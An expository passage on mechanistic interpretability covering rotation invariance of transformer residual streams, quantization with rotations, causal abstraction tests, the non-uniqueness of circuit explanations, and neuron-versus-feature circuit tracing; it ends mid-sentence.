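The earlier description of an MLP layer left out a rescaling step that limits which changes of axes are allowed. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length (up to a constant) before each layer reads it and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. A rotation doesn't affect the division because it preserves lengths; $(1, 2)$ and $(2.12, 0.71)$ both have length $\sqrt5$. The learned numbers do treat the coordinates differently, but one can multiply them into the next weight matrix beforehand. LayerNorm, another version of the step, also subtracts the average of all the coordinates, and one can build that subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues,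 2024) proved that after these adjustments any rotation or reflection leaves the transformer's output unchanged, and named this property computational invariance. One could also stretch or skew the axes if there were no normalisation step, but a stretch changes the length by which RMSNorm divides, which changes the outputs.

Computers round their numbers, so the theorem was worth checking on a real model. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a language model whose normalisation step they had modified to treat all axes alike. On average, the rotations raised its test loss, initially about 3.02, by a tiny amount, much less than the loss varies between models trained from different random starts.

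The two sets of axes are equivalent under the first of the five questions from the previous section, because the translation between them is exact, runs both ways and covers interventions. Changing axes can still be useful. *SliceGPT* chooses the rotation so that the new axes are principal components: the first follows the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later one follows the direction of most remaining variation. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, but the last few coordinates now carry little of the variation, and one can delete them along with their rows and columns in the weight matrices. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B this way and kept 99% of its average performance on a set of standard tasks. This is a practical case of what Hunt means by a reformulation that matters, since knowing the right axes makes it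 possible to delete coordinates with little loss of performance.

### Where the nonlinear function gets in the way

All of this depends on using only matrices, sums and lengths between applying the rotation and undoing it. The hidden layer of an MLP doesn't meet that condition. For example, ReLU turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the vector clockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes $(0, -1.41)$, which ReLU turns into $(0, 0)$. No rotation can turn $(0, 0)$ back into $(1, 0)$, because rotations don't move the origin.

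Adding a constant afterwards wouldn't help either. If one rotates the vector $(-1, -1)$ before the ReLU, it also ends up at $(0, 0)$, whereas without the rotation the two vectors give $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$. The rotated layer gives the same output for both, so nothing later in the network can recover the difference. Some changes to the hidden layer that don't mix neurons are still harmless. One can swap two neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$.

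The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky compared two ways of describing a neural network in his chapter "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models" in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), whose title was then a common name for neural networks. A neural description lists the activity of each unit. A conceptual description lists how strongly each of several patterns is present, where each pattern is spread over many units and stands for a concept. Smolensky argued that the two descriptions are equivalent in a linear network but not in a nonlinear one.

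A little algebra shows why. Suppose $W$ is a square matrix that takes one layer's activities $x$ to the next layer's, and $P$ converts activities of units into strengths of patterns. In a linear network

$$P(Wx) = (P\,W P^{-1})\,(Px),$$

so the patterns obey a law of the same kind as the units: a fixed matrix turns the old list into the new one. Nothing in the law would tell an observer which list belonged to the units. With a nonlinear function $f$ the right side becomes $P\,f\big(W P^{-1}(Px)\big)$. Here $f$ still acts on the units one at a time, so to find the new strength of a single pattern one generally has to convert back to units, apply $f$, and convert again.

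A description in terms of patterns may still be true. One can write the hidden activations of an MLP layer in rotated coordinates and translate every statement about them. But it is wrong to assume that each rotated coordinate goes through the nonlinear function on its own. Someone who assumed this about $(1, -1)$ would predict $(0, 0)$ in the rotated coordinates, while the correct value is $(0.71, -0.71)$. A disagreement on this point is substantive, because one can settle it by computing the layer.

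This gives the hidden layer its privileged basis. By the same reasoning, the vector that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream has no privileged basis, even though it is only one matrix multiplication away from the hidden layer. It is therefore risky to call the coordinates of both "neurons". Arora and colleagues found that the circuits they traced in MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than those in MLP outputs.

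### Single units against random directions

Early experiments on image classifiers gave conflicting answers about whether meaningful properties do line up with single neurons.

Szegedy and colleagues raised the doubt in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a network trained on handwritten digits and collected the images that activated a given unit most strongly. These images shared a recognisable trait, such as a round stroke at the upper left. But when they chose images using a random direction instead of a unit, the top images seemed to have just as much in common. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents.

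Bau and colleagues tested the idea more strictly in *Network Dissection* (2017). They counted how many visual concepts matched at least one unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, then gradually rotated that layer's activations towards random axes. The later layers can undo such a rotation, so the rotated network classifies every image exactly as before. Yet the number of concepts that matched a unit fell as the rotation increased. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reported a significant drop after a full rotation in two copies of AlexNet, one trained to recognise places and the other objects.

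Both sets of observations may be correct. If a network gives similar activations to similar images, the top few images along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. That resemblance is little evidence of how many concepts the axes pick out in total. The count in *Network Dissection* is more direct evidence, and it is higher for the neurons than for random directions.

Random directions are a weak baseline, though. Dey and colleagues compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, which are also a rotation of the neuron axes, but one chosen to capture as much variance as possible in the fewest directions. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance in the activations, and it took 2,782 neurons to account for as much. That gap was partly guaranteed by how principal components are defined, but two other results were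 not. In most layers, ablating the leading principal components reduced the network's accuracy more than ablating the neurons with the highest variance. And when 22 people had to tell a correctly ordered series of images for a unit from a shuffled one, they did better on average with principal components in every layer. In this older network, at least, neurons seem to be better axes than random directions but worse than axes chosen from the data.

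### The uneven coordinates that training leaves behind

The researcher Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as those in any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah later found between 20 and 60 such outlier coordinates in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. If the architecture treats all axes of the residual stream alike, no coordinate should stand out. A strong signal that points in an arbitrary direction should spread over all 1,280 coordinates, with each getting about $1/\sqrt{1280}$ of it, or 3%.

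They measured the unevenness by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Numbers from a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3, while a vector of 1,280 coordinates, all but one of them zero, has a kurtosis of almost 1,280. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but when the researchers rotated the same activations at random, it fell to almost exactly 3. The large signals therefore lay along the coordinate axes, even though, by the argument above, the choice of axes makes no difference to what the network can compute.

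The cause had to be something that handles coordinates one at a time. Part of LayerNorm does, but outliers also appeared in a model without that part. Rounding does too, so the researchers trained models in which every layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through a fixed random rotation. These models learned as well as ordinary ones and had no outliers in the stream. The outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates where the layers did their computations when all layers shared one rotation, but nearly disappeared when each layer had its own. These results made rounding an unlikely explanation. The remaining candidate was Adam, the training algorithm, which scales each weight's update by that weight's own gradient history and so depends on the axes used to store the weights.

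Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested the suspicion in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam, but stayed at the bell-curve value throughout with gradient descent. They call the result conclusive, and for this model it is hard to see what else could explain it. But they tested only one very small model, and repeating the comparison on a large one would take a lot of compute, because gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss.

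A claim about the axes of the residual stream can be substantive if it concerns training. Two people who disagree about whether training favours the coordinate axes expect different results from retraining with another algorithm. If they disagree only about whether a finished model contains outlier coordinates or unusually strong directions, they can translate one description into the other, because a rotated copy of the model has the same strong directions but they no longer line up with its coordinates.

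### Rotating before rounding

Engineers often quantize a model, storing each number with only a few bits to save memory and time, and the outliers make this harder. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, as ReLU does, so two networks that are equivalent in exact arithmetic can behave differently once quantized.

A 4-bit format that can hold whole numbers from −7 to 7 stores the activations $(70, 4)$ more accurately if they are rotated first. Without rotation, a simple scheme divides the vector by 10, so that its largest entry becomes 7, and rounds. The second entry becomes 0.4, which rounds to 0, so multiplying by 10 again returns $(70, 0)$. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives about $(52.3, -46.7)$. When this is scaled so that its largest entry is 7, neither entry rounds to 0. Undoing the scaling and rotation after rounding gives about $(68.7, 5.3)$, an error less than half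 as large.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) does this to entire language models. It uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size, so every old coordinate contributes equally to each new one. (The matrix $R$ above is one, apart from a sign.) In the residual stream, the rotation can be multiplied into the weights in advance, so it adds no computation when the model runs. The hidden layer of the MLP also has outliers, but the rotation there can't be multiplied into $W_{in}$, because it has to come after the nonlinear function. *QuaRot* instead rotates $h$ for every token as the model runs, and modifies $W_{out}$ to undo the rotation.

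*QuaRot* (2024) reports results for Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. One measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, where lower is better. At full precision, the model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.47. With weights, activations and stored attention data all at 4 bits, it scored 6.10 using *QuaRot*'s method and between 8.87 and 83.12 using three earlier methods. With *QuaRot*'s method, the model's average accuracy on six standard tasks fell from 69.8% to 65.6%, while that of the model with 70 billion parameters fell from 77.1% to 76.0%.

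These comparisons probably overstate what the rotation does by itself, because the competing methods also differ in other ways. One of the closest competitors, Atom, keeps 128 outlier coordinates at higher precision. When both methods used a separate scale for every 128 numbers, *QuaRot* had a perplexity of 5.93 against Atom's 6.03 on the smallest model, and the two tied on the middle-sized one.

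The choice of rotation provides cleaner evidence. In exact arithmetic, the network is the same whichever rotation is used. But *DFRot* (2024), which surveys this line of work, reports that randomised Hadamard matrices give better results after rounding than other random rotations. It also reports that two later methods, SpinQuant and OSTQuant, improved the results significantly by training the rotation.

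## Small networks in which every explanation was counted

Two accounts that differ only by a rotation of the residual stream don't compete, because each translates exactly into the other. More often, two accounts differ on which intermediate step a network computes, and nobody has a translation between them. Researchers then have to test each account against the network. The main formal test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, and in very small networks they can run it on every candidate explanation instead of only the few that somebody thought of.

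### The same swap in the algorithm and in the network

In causal abstraction, an explanation consists of an algorithm with named variables and a map from the network's activations to values of those variables. The explanation fits if the network responds to interventions as the algorithm does.

Take a task with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The right answer is "yes" if the two pairs are alike, meaning that both consist of equal inputs or both of unequal ones. (Psychologists give children and chimpanzees versions of this task with shapes and faces.) The candidate algorithm sets $B_1 = 1$ if $x_1 = x_2$ and $B_1 = 0$ otherwise, sets $B_2$ in the same way from the second pair, and answers "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$. The network is a cut-down version of one that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use as an illustration. It computes

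$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

and answers "yes" when $y = |h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4|$ is zero.

The map assigns $B_1$ to the first two neurons and $B_2$ to the other two. $B_1$ is 1 if its two neurons are equal, which happens only when both are zero, and 0 otherwise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the general definition, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables and a function that determines its value from theirs.

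The test uses a base input and a source input. It copies the value of $B_1$ from the algorithm's source run into the algorithm's base run, and copies the activations of the matching neurons from the network's source run into the network's base run.

| Run | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 1, 0, 1) | $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$: no | $h = (0, 0, 0, 1)$, $y = 1$: no |
| Source input (0, 1, 1, 1) | $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 1$: no | $h = (0, 1, 0, 0)$, $y = 1$: no |
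| Base input after the swap | $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 0$: yes | $h = (0, 1, 0, 1)$, $y = 0$: yes |

The outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the two outputs agree, and 16 possible inputs give 256 such pairs. This map scores 100%. A map that assigned $B_1$ to neuron 1 alone would miss half of the mechanism and still score 168 out of 256, or about 66%, so a middling score is weak evidence for an explanation.

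Trained networks are seldom so tidy. In earlier work, Geiger and four colleagues found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables in a network trained on this task, but they found a match after rotating a hidden layer's activations. They used distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation by gradient descent so that swaps in the rotated coordinates have the effects the algorithm predicts. The alignment map is the function that converts activations to new coordinates before the swap and back afterwards.

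### Forty-five thousand explanations of XOR

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether only one explanation passes such tests, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched in two ways. In the first, which starts with circuits, they tried every subnetwork, kept those that still computed XOR without error, and looked for ways to label each remaining neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, 45,543 in all.

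The second search starts with an algorithm, here a formula that builds XOR from simpler gates, and looks for groups of neurons that match the formula's intermediate gates with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas on this network. Both fitted, giving 159 different mappings, not counting any that a more general mapping already covered.

As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline was no longer significant after four gates.

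To see whether the problem disappears in bigger networks, Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the standard MNIST image collection. Two of its layers had 128 neurons each, but the last few had only three each, and those last layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so if the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

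### Which of these explanations conflict?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if their algorithms differ, or if they locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations they counted conflict under that definition, but fewer do if a conflict requires different predictions.

If a connection in a circuit makes no difference to any answer, the search counts the circuit both with and without it. Six such connections turn one perfect circuit into 64 if they can be added in any combination. The published totals don't separate circuits that contain one another from circuits that have little in common, so we can't tell much from the figure of 85 about how many rival mechanisms there are. Two perfect circuits with no hidden neurons in common would be more interesting, but it would still be true of both that they are enough to compute XOR. The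 two explanations would conflict if someone added that one of the circuits is the network's only way of computing XOR. The completeness score can test that claim because it measures what remains after removing the circuit.

The interpretations are harder to sort out, but Méloux and colleagues list all 24 for one circuit from a second XOR network. They differ mostly in how they convert graded activations into zeros and ones. For example, the first neuron of the first hidden layer has three levels of activation, and the cutoff between zero and one can be either below or above the middle level.

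| Inputs | Activation | Cut at −0.003 | Cut at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | between the cuts | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower cut, the neuron is a "not both" gate, and with the higher cut it is a "neither" gate. Both labels correctly summarize the same three levels. They conflict only if each researcher also claims that the rest of the network uses only the 0 or 1 given by their own cut. The first researcher would then expect no change when the neuron's value on the inputs (0, 0) replaces its value on (0, 1), while the second might well expect one.

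On the four possible inputs, the 24 interpretations reduce to six, which differ only in such cuts. Each of the six has four versions, which differ on combinations of values that no input produces. For example, one version labels a second-layer neuron "first or second" and another labels it "first", where "first" and "second" are the values of two earlier neurons. These labels disagree only when the first value is 0 and the second is 1, which in this interpretation would require both inputs to be 1 and 0 at the same time. But running the network on (0, 0) and copying in the first neuron's value from a run on (1, 1) produces this combination. The labels therefore differ in substance, and this swap could help to settle the disagreement.

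The second search makes swaps of this kind, and it found far fewer explanations on the same network. The first search found 114,230 interpretations across 59 circuits. In the second, only four of 56 formulas fitted, through twelve mappings in total. Across the networks trained with the basic set-up, the first search averaged about 107,000 interpretations and the second about 10 mappings. The two searches don't cover the same candidates, so their counts aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that many of the first search's interpretations fitted only because it didn't intervene.

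The four formulas form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in how they label the intermediate gates. One pair is "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or neither)". By De Morgan's laws, exchanging 0 and 1 in those labels turns each formula into the other. The other pair adds a check for "A or B" after the result is already determined. Counting each pair as one formula reduces the twelve mappings to six. Two of the six map the shorter formula onto the network, and they differ over which of two neurons carries "A or B". Each neuron passed the swap test on its own, so both claims are true unless one is taken to mean that no other neuron carries "A or B".

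Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simple explanations would remove the remaining ambiguity, and ask why one should dismiss a quite different explanation because it needs one more node. They also consider accepting several explanations, as physicists do with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, so long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people to change it. But the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian descriptions of a spring can be translated into each other, as can many of the XOR explanations. Where there is no translation, researchers can usually still make another swap.

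### When the map does the work

An alignment map can also make the test too easy. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit in which one gate, with output $D_1$, compares the first pair of inputs, but the circuit doesn't use the result. A second gate, with output $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. If we define $B_1$ as $D_1$, and let $B_2$ be 1 exactly when $D_1 = D_2$, the circuit translates perfectly into the algorithm that compares the pairs one at a time. But setting $B_1$ to 1 in the algorithm then corresponds to rebuilding the circuit's second gate so that it compares only the last two inputs. It is doubtful whether such a circuit implements the algorithm in any useful sense.

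Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map may be any one-to-one function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task fits, with a perfect score, any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the set of inputs is countable and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that every output can be reached from some state of each layer.

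The last two assumptions explain why the result holds. If each input produces a different state in a layer, the state identifies the input. A complicated enough map can therefore contain a table of the algorithm's variable for every input, and write the value into a separate coordinate. After the swap, the map has to turn the altered coordinates back into activations. Since every output is reachable, some set of activations always leads to the output the algorithm requires. In effect, the algorithm runs inside the map, and the network provides little more than a way to identify the input and produce an output.

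With such maps, one researcher could say that a network compares two pairs of inputs separately, and another could say that it copies the first input and does everything else in one step. Both explanations would pass, and the dispute would have no substance because neither researcher would have ruled out any result.

The proof only shows that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. On the task with two pairs, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the early layers of a small network and much worse in the third. Researchers had taken such patterns as a clue to where a network stores its variables. With nonlinear maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complicated maps scored over 80%.

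Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers published copies from every stage of training. The task was indirect-object identification, in which the model reads a sentence about Juana and Kristi and has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Of the four sizes tested, only the larger two, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps reached perfect scores in untrained models of all four sizes.

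The map scored low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the training sentences. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a rule that the model follows. Testing on new combinations of familiar names would not have revealed this, because the maps did generalise to those. A convincing test must use inputs that differ from the training inputs in whatever respect the map could have memorised.

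### What could justify a simpler map

One reply is to restrict the maps allowed between network and algorithm. Geiger and colleagues do this in their definition, under which a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps. They regard generalisation and prediction as the most useful guides to choosing that class. The usual choice is rotations or other linear maps. Unless there is a reason for the restriction, it could make the test wrong as well as informative.

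One reason to favor linear maps is that the next layer starts by multiplying activations by a matrix, so a single neuron there can extract a linear coordinate directly. Extracting a variable that is stored nonlinearly may take several layers. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a decent heuristic, used in both neuroscience and machine learning. It supports linear maps when the claim is that a nearby layer uses the variable, but the support is weaker when many layers lie between the variable and its use.

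Geiger and colleagues cite exceptions to linear encoding in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store its position in the sequence, so no linear map separates the two. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that realised a causal variable nonlinearly, although Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly.

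The Pythia experiments offer some support for linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complex nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly throughout training. A measure is more useful if it tracks what a model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map may partly learn the task.

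Linear maps can also invent a mechanism. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start from a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and add one neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The neuron cannot affect anything. Suppose that its value $g$ is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Suppose also that another coordinate $n$ carries grammatical number, that it is −0.5 for both of these singular subjects, and that the model writes "are" when $n$ is positive. Now rotate the two coordinates by 45 degrees:

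$$u = \frac{n + g}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{n - g}{\sqrt 2}.$$

"The man" becomes about $(-1.06, 0.35)$ and "the woman" about $(0.35, -1.06)$. Copying $u$ from "the woman" into "the man" gives $(0.35, 0.35)$, which converts back to $n = 0.5$, so the model outputs "are". This happens because the rotation has combined a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. The result makes it look as though the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, when it does not.

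Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They found parasites in two real tasks, syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the toy case, other experiments easily reveal the error. The unaltered model writes "is" after both subjects, and deleting the gender neuron changes nothing. The claim that gender controls the verb therefore differs in substance from the claim that it doesn't, although a test that relied only on swaps along $u$ might support the wrong one.

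### Fifteen circuits for copying

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but one can search repeatedly and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a copying task. The model receives a series of tokens such as A B C D, later receives A B C again, and has to produce D. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency in the training data, and added a control condition that drew tokens according to their frequency. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. The extraction method, ACDC, removes connections between attention heads and MLP layers when doing so has little effect on the output.

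The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common ones and contained different connections, but the models seem to copy both by much the same mechanism. Connections that appeared in only one frequency band's circuit generally helped just as much in the other bands. In every model above the smallest, the connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked. Even repeated extractions within a single band gave different circuits, much as dictionaries can differ between training runs.

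Makou and colleagues checked that their circuit tests could detect a known difference, since finding no difference would otherwise mean little. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of the trained models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit tests detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the tests had at least an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's accuracy advantage on its own band only if that advantage was larger than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The tests would also have missed specialisation in individual token positions or in features inside a component.

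A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections the test keeps. Even if a circuit includes only one of an attention head's ten outgoing connections, many researchers test it with all ten. In this study, that practice raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections, and it hid the differences between circuits that the study was about.

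Suppose two researchers disagree about which of one model's 15 circuits is the real copying circuit. If neither expects performance to differ on any band, their disagreement is only about wording. But if one of them concludes that rare tokens go through a separate mechanism, that claim is substantive, and these results count against it.

### Twelve neurons and their 4,096 subsets

Some claims about neurons are also more specific than the evidence behind them. The interpretability company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. This shows that the group matters, but not that every neuron in it does, or that no other group could have the same effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used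 smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

His questions required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. For each question he chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model answered the first step alone. The model then gave the intermediate answer, "France" instead of "Paris", for 9 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Random neurons never had this effect. Changing all 12 neurons was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subsets had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

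Many groups also contained two subsets with no neuron in common, each able to reverse which of the two answers the model scored higher. Yavuz found such pairs for 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 questions on which the full group had this effect. He compared only the scores and didn't check what text the model would generate.

The different subsets may be parts of one pooled effect rather than rival mechanisms, because the neurons' effects nearly add up. If they added up exactly and all pushed in the same direction, two separate subsets could each reverse the model's preference for the right answer if each had an effect at least as large as the margin of that preference. The group's total effect would then have to be at least twice the margin, so alternative subsets should be more common when the margin is small. Yavuz found them for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4 and for 4 of 13 with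 a larger one, although he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data.

Another of his experiments shows that the choice of intervention can mislead more than the choice of neurons. In a smaller Qwen model, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed this constant signal, but there was no evidence that the neurons held information about the capital, as the zeroing result alone might suggest.

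### Comparing interpretations that nobody has written down

All these tests begin with a stated explanation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead ask whether two models share an interpretation without first specifying what it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

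Among the XOR explanations, the two formulas connected by De Morgan's laws satisfy the definition, because exchanging 0 and 1 turns any implementation of one into an implementation of the other. The labels "first or second" and "first" fail it, since some network gives different results when the first value is 0 and the second is 1. Comparing all possible implementations reveals this difference, which a single network's ordinary behaviour may not.

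No one can examine all implementations, so Sun and Toneva take samples. They alter components that lie outside a model's circuit for the task, which should change the activations while leaving the interpretation as it was. Then they measure how closely a linear map can convert one model's activations into another's. If two models share an interpretation, an altered version of the first should be no more similar to the first than the second model is. If they don't, each model should resemble its own altered versions more. Each round makes this comparison once from each side and counts how often a model's own version is at least as close. Let $s$ be the total after $n$ rounds. The score is

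$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If a model's own version is closer half the time, $s$ is about $n$ and congruity is 1. If its own version is always closer, $s$ is $2n$ and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked the method on transformers for which they knew the answer. They programmed six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two rely on counting. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not distinguish the algorithms. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score seems to reflect how much two algorithms differ.

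Sun and Toneva then turned to indirect-object identification, for which earlier researchers had reported one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, compared with 0.13 between them. If the result holds up, one could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to one many times larger. However, two of the Pythia models showed unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

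The method doesn't require describing an algorithm, but it still needs a circuit to determine which components are safe to alter, and Méloux and colleagues showed that circuits needn't be unique. Its similarity measure also allows only linear maps, so it depends on the same unproven assumption about how networks store information. Two models that follow the same algorithm could get a low score if they encode the same variables in different nonlinear ways.

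## Tracing one behaviour through neurons and through learned features

Nobody can list every explanation of a behaviour in a large language model, so researchers rank the units, keep the highest-ranked ones and check how much of the behaviour survives. Marks and colleagues used this test to compare neurons with learned features on subject-verb agreement in a small model, and the neurons did badly. Arora and colleagues closed the gap on a larger model by changing where in the layer they looked for neurons and how they ranked them.

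### The agreement test on Llama

The experiments used four tasks and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The learned features came from Llama Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on that model.

| Task | Start of the sentence | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
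| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each sentence had a counterpart with the subject switched between singular and plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs per task to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to evaluate it. They measured the behaviour as $m$, the model's raw score for the right verb minus its raw score for the wrong one.

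To find a circuit, they gave every unit an attribution score, which estimates how much the unit contributes to $m$. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. They kept the $k$ highest-scoring units, replaced the others with their averages, and computed faithfulness and completeness. Repeating this for many values of $k$ shows how large a circuit must be to work.

They ran the test on the coordinates of the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, which are neurons in the loose sense, and on the MLP activations $h$, which are neurons in the strict sense. The SAEs covered the first three.

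### Before or after the second weight matrix

The choice of model can't explain why circuits of MLP outputs were a hundred times larger than circuits of MLP activations, because the comparison used the same model, tasks and scoring method for both. Arora and colleagues found about the same ratio in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google.

A rough calculation suggests why one matrix multiplication matters so much. $W_{out}$ adds a weighted copy of each neuron's activation to all 4,096 coordinates of Llama's residual stream. If one neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and each coordinate passes on an equal share of its effect, then a circuit can keep the whole effect with one unit before the multiplication but needs 2,048 units to keep half of it afterwards. Arora and colleagues give a similar reason, that the hidden layer has a privileged basis.

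The attribution scores fit this explanation. MLP activations had a wider spread of scores than MLP outputs, with more extreme values, so a few units could account for more of the total. The layers that seemed to handle agreement also differed. The highest-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring MLP activations were distributed across all depths of the model.

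### Averaging the slope

Even after this change, the learned features were still somewhat ahead. The rest of the gap came from the attribution scores.

The direct way to score a unit is to give it its value from the counterpart sentence and run the model again, which is called an interchange intervention. Llama has nearly 460,000 MLP neurons at every token position, so doing this for each of them would take too long. Attribution patching is a shortcut that scores a unit by multiplying the slope of $m$ with respect to the unit's value by the difference between its two values. A single backward pass (the calculation that training uses to adjust weights) gives the slopes for all units at once.

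The shortcut fails when the slope changes between the two values. In the toy layer from the first section, neuron 1 is 4 for "The teachers" and 1 for "The teacher". Suppose a later step computes $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 2)$. Changing the neuron from 4 to 1 lowers $m$ from 2 to 0, so the real effect is 2. The score is $3 \times 1 = 3$ if we use the slope at 4, and $3 \times 0 = 0$ if we use the slope at 1.

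Integrated gradients average the slope over several points between the two values. If a unit has the value $v$ on the sentence and $v'$ on its counterpart, its score is

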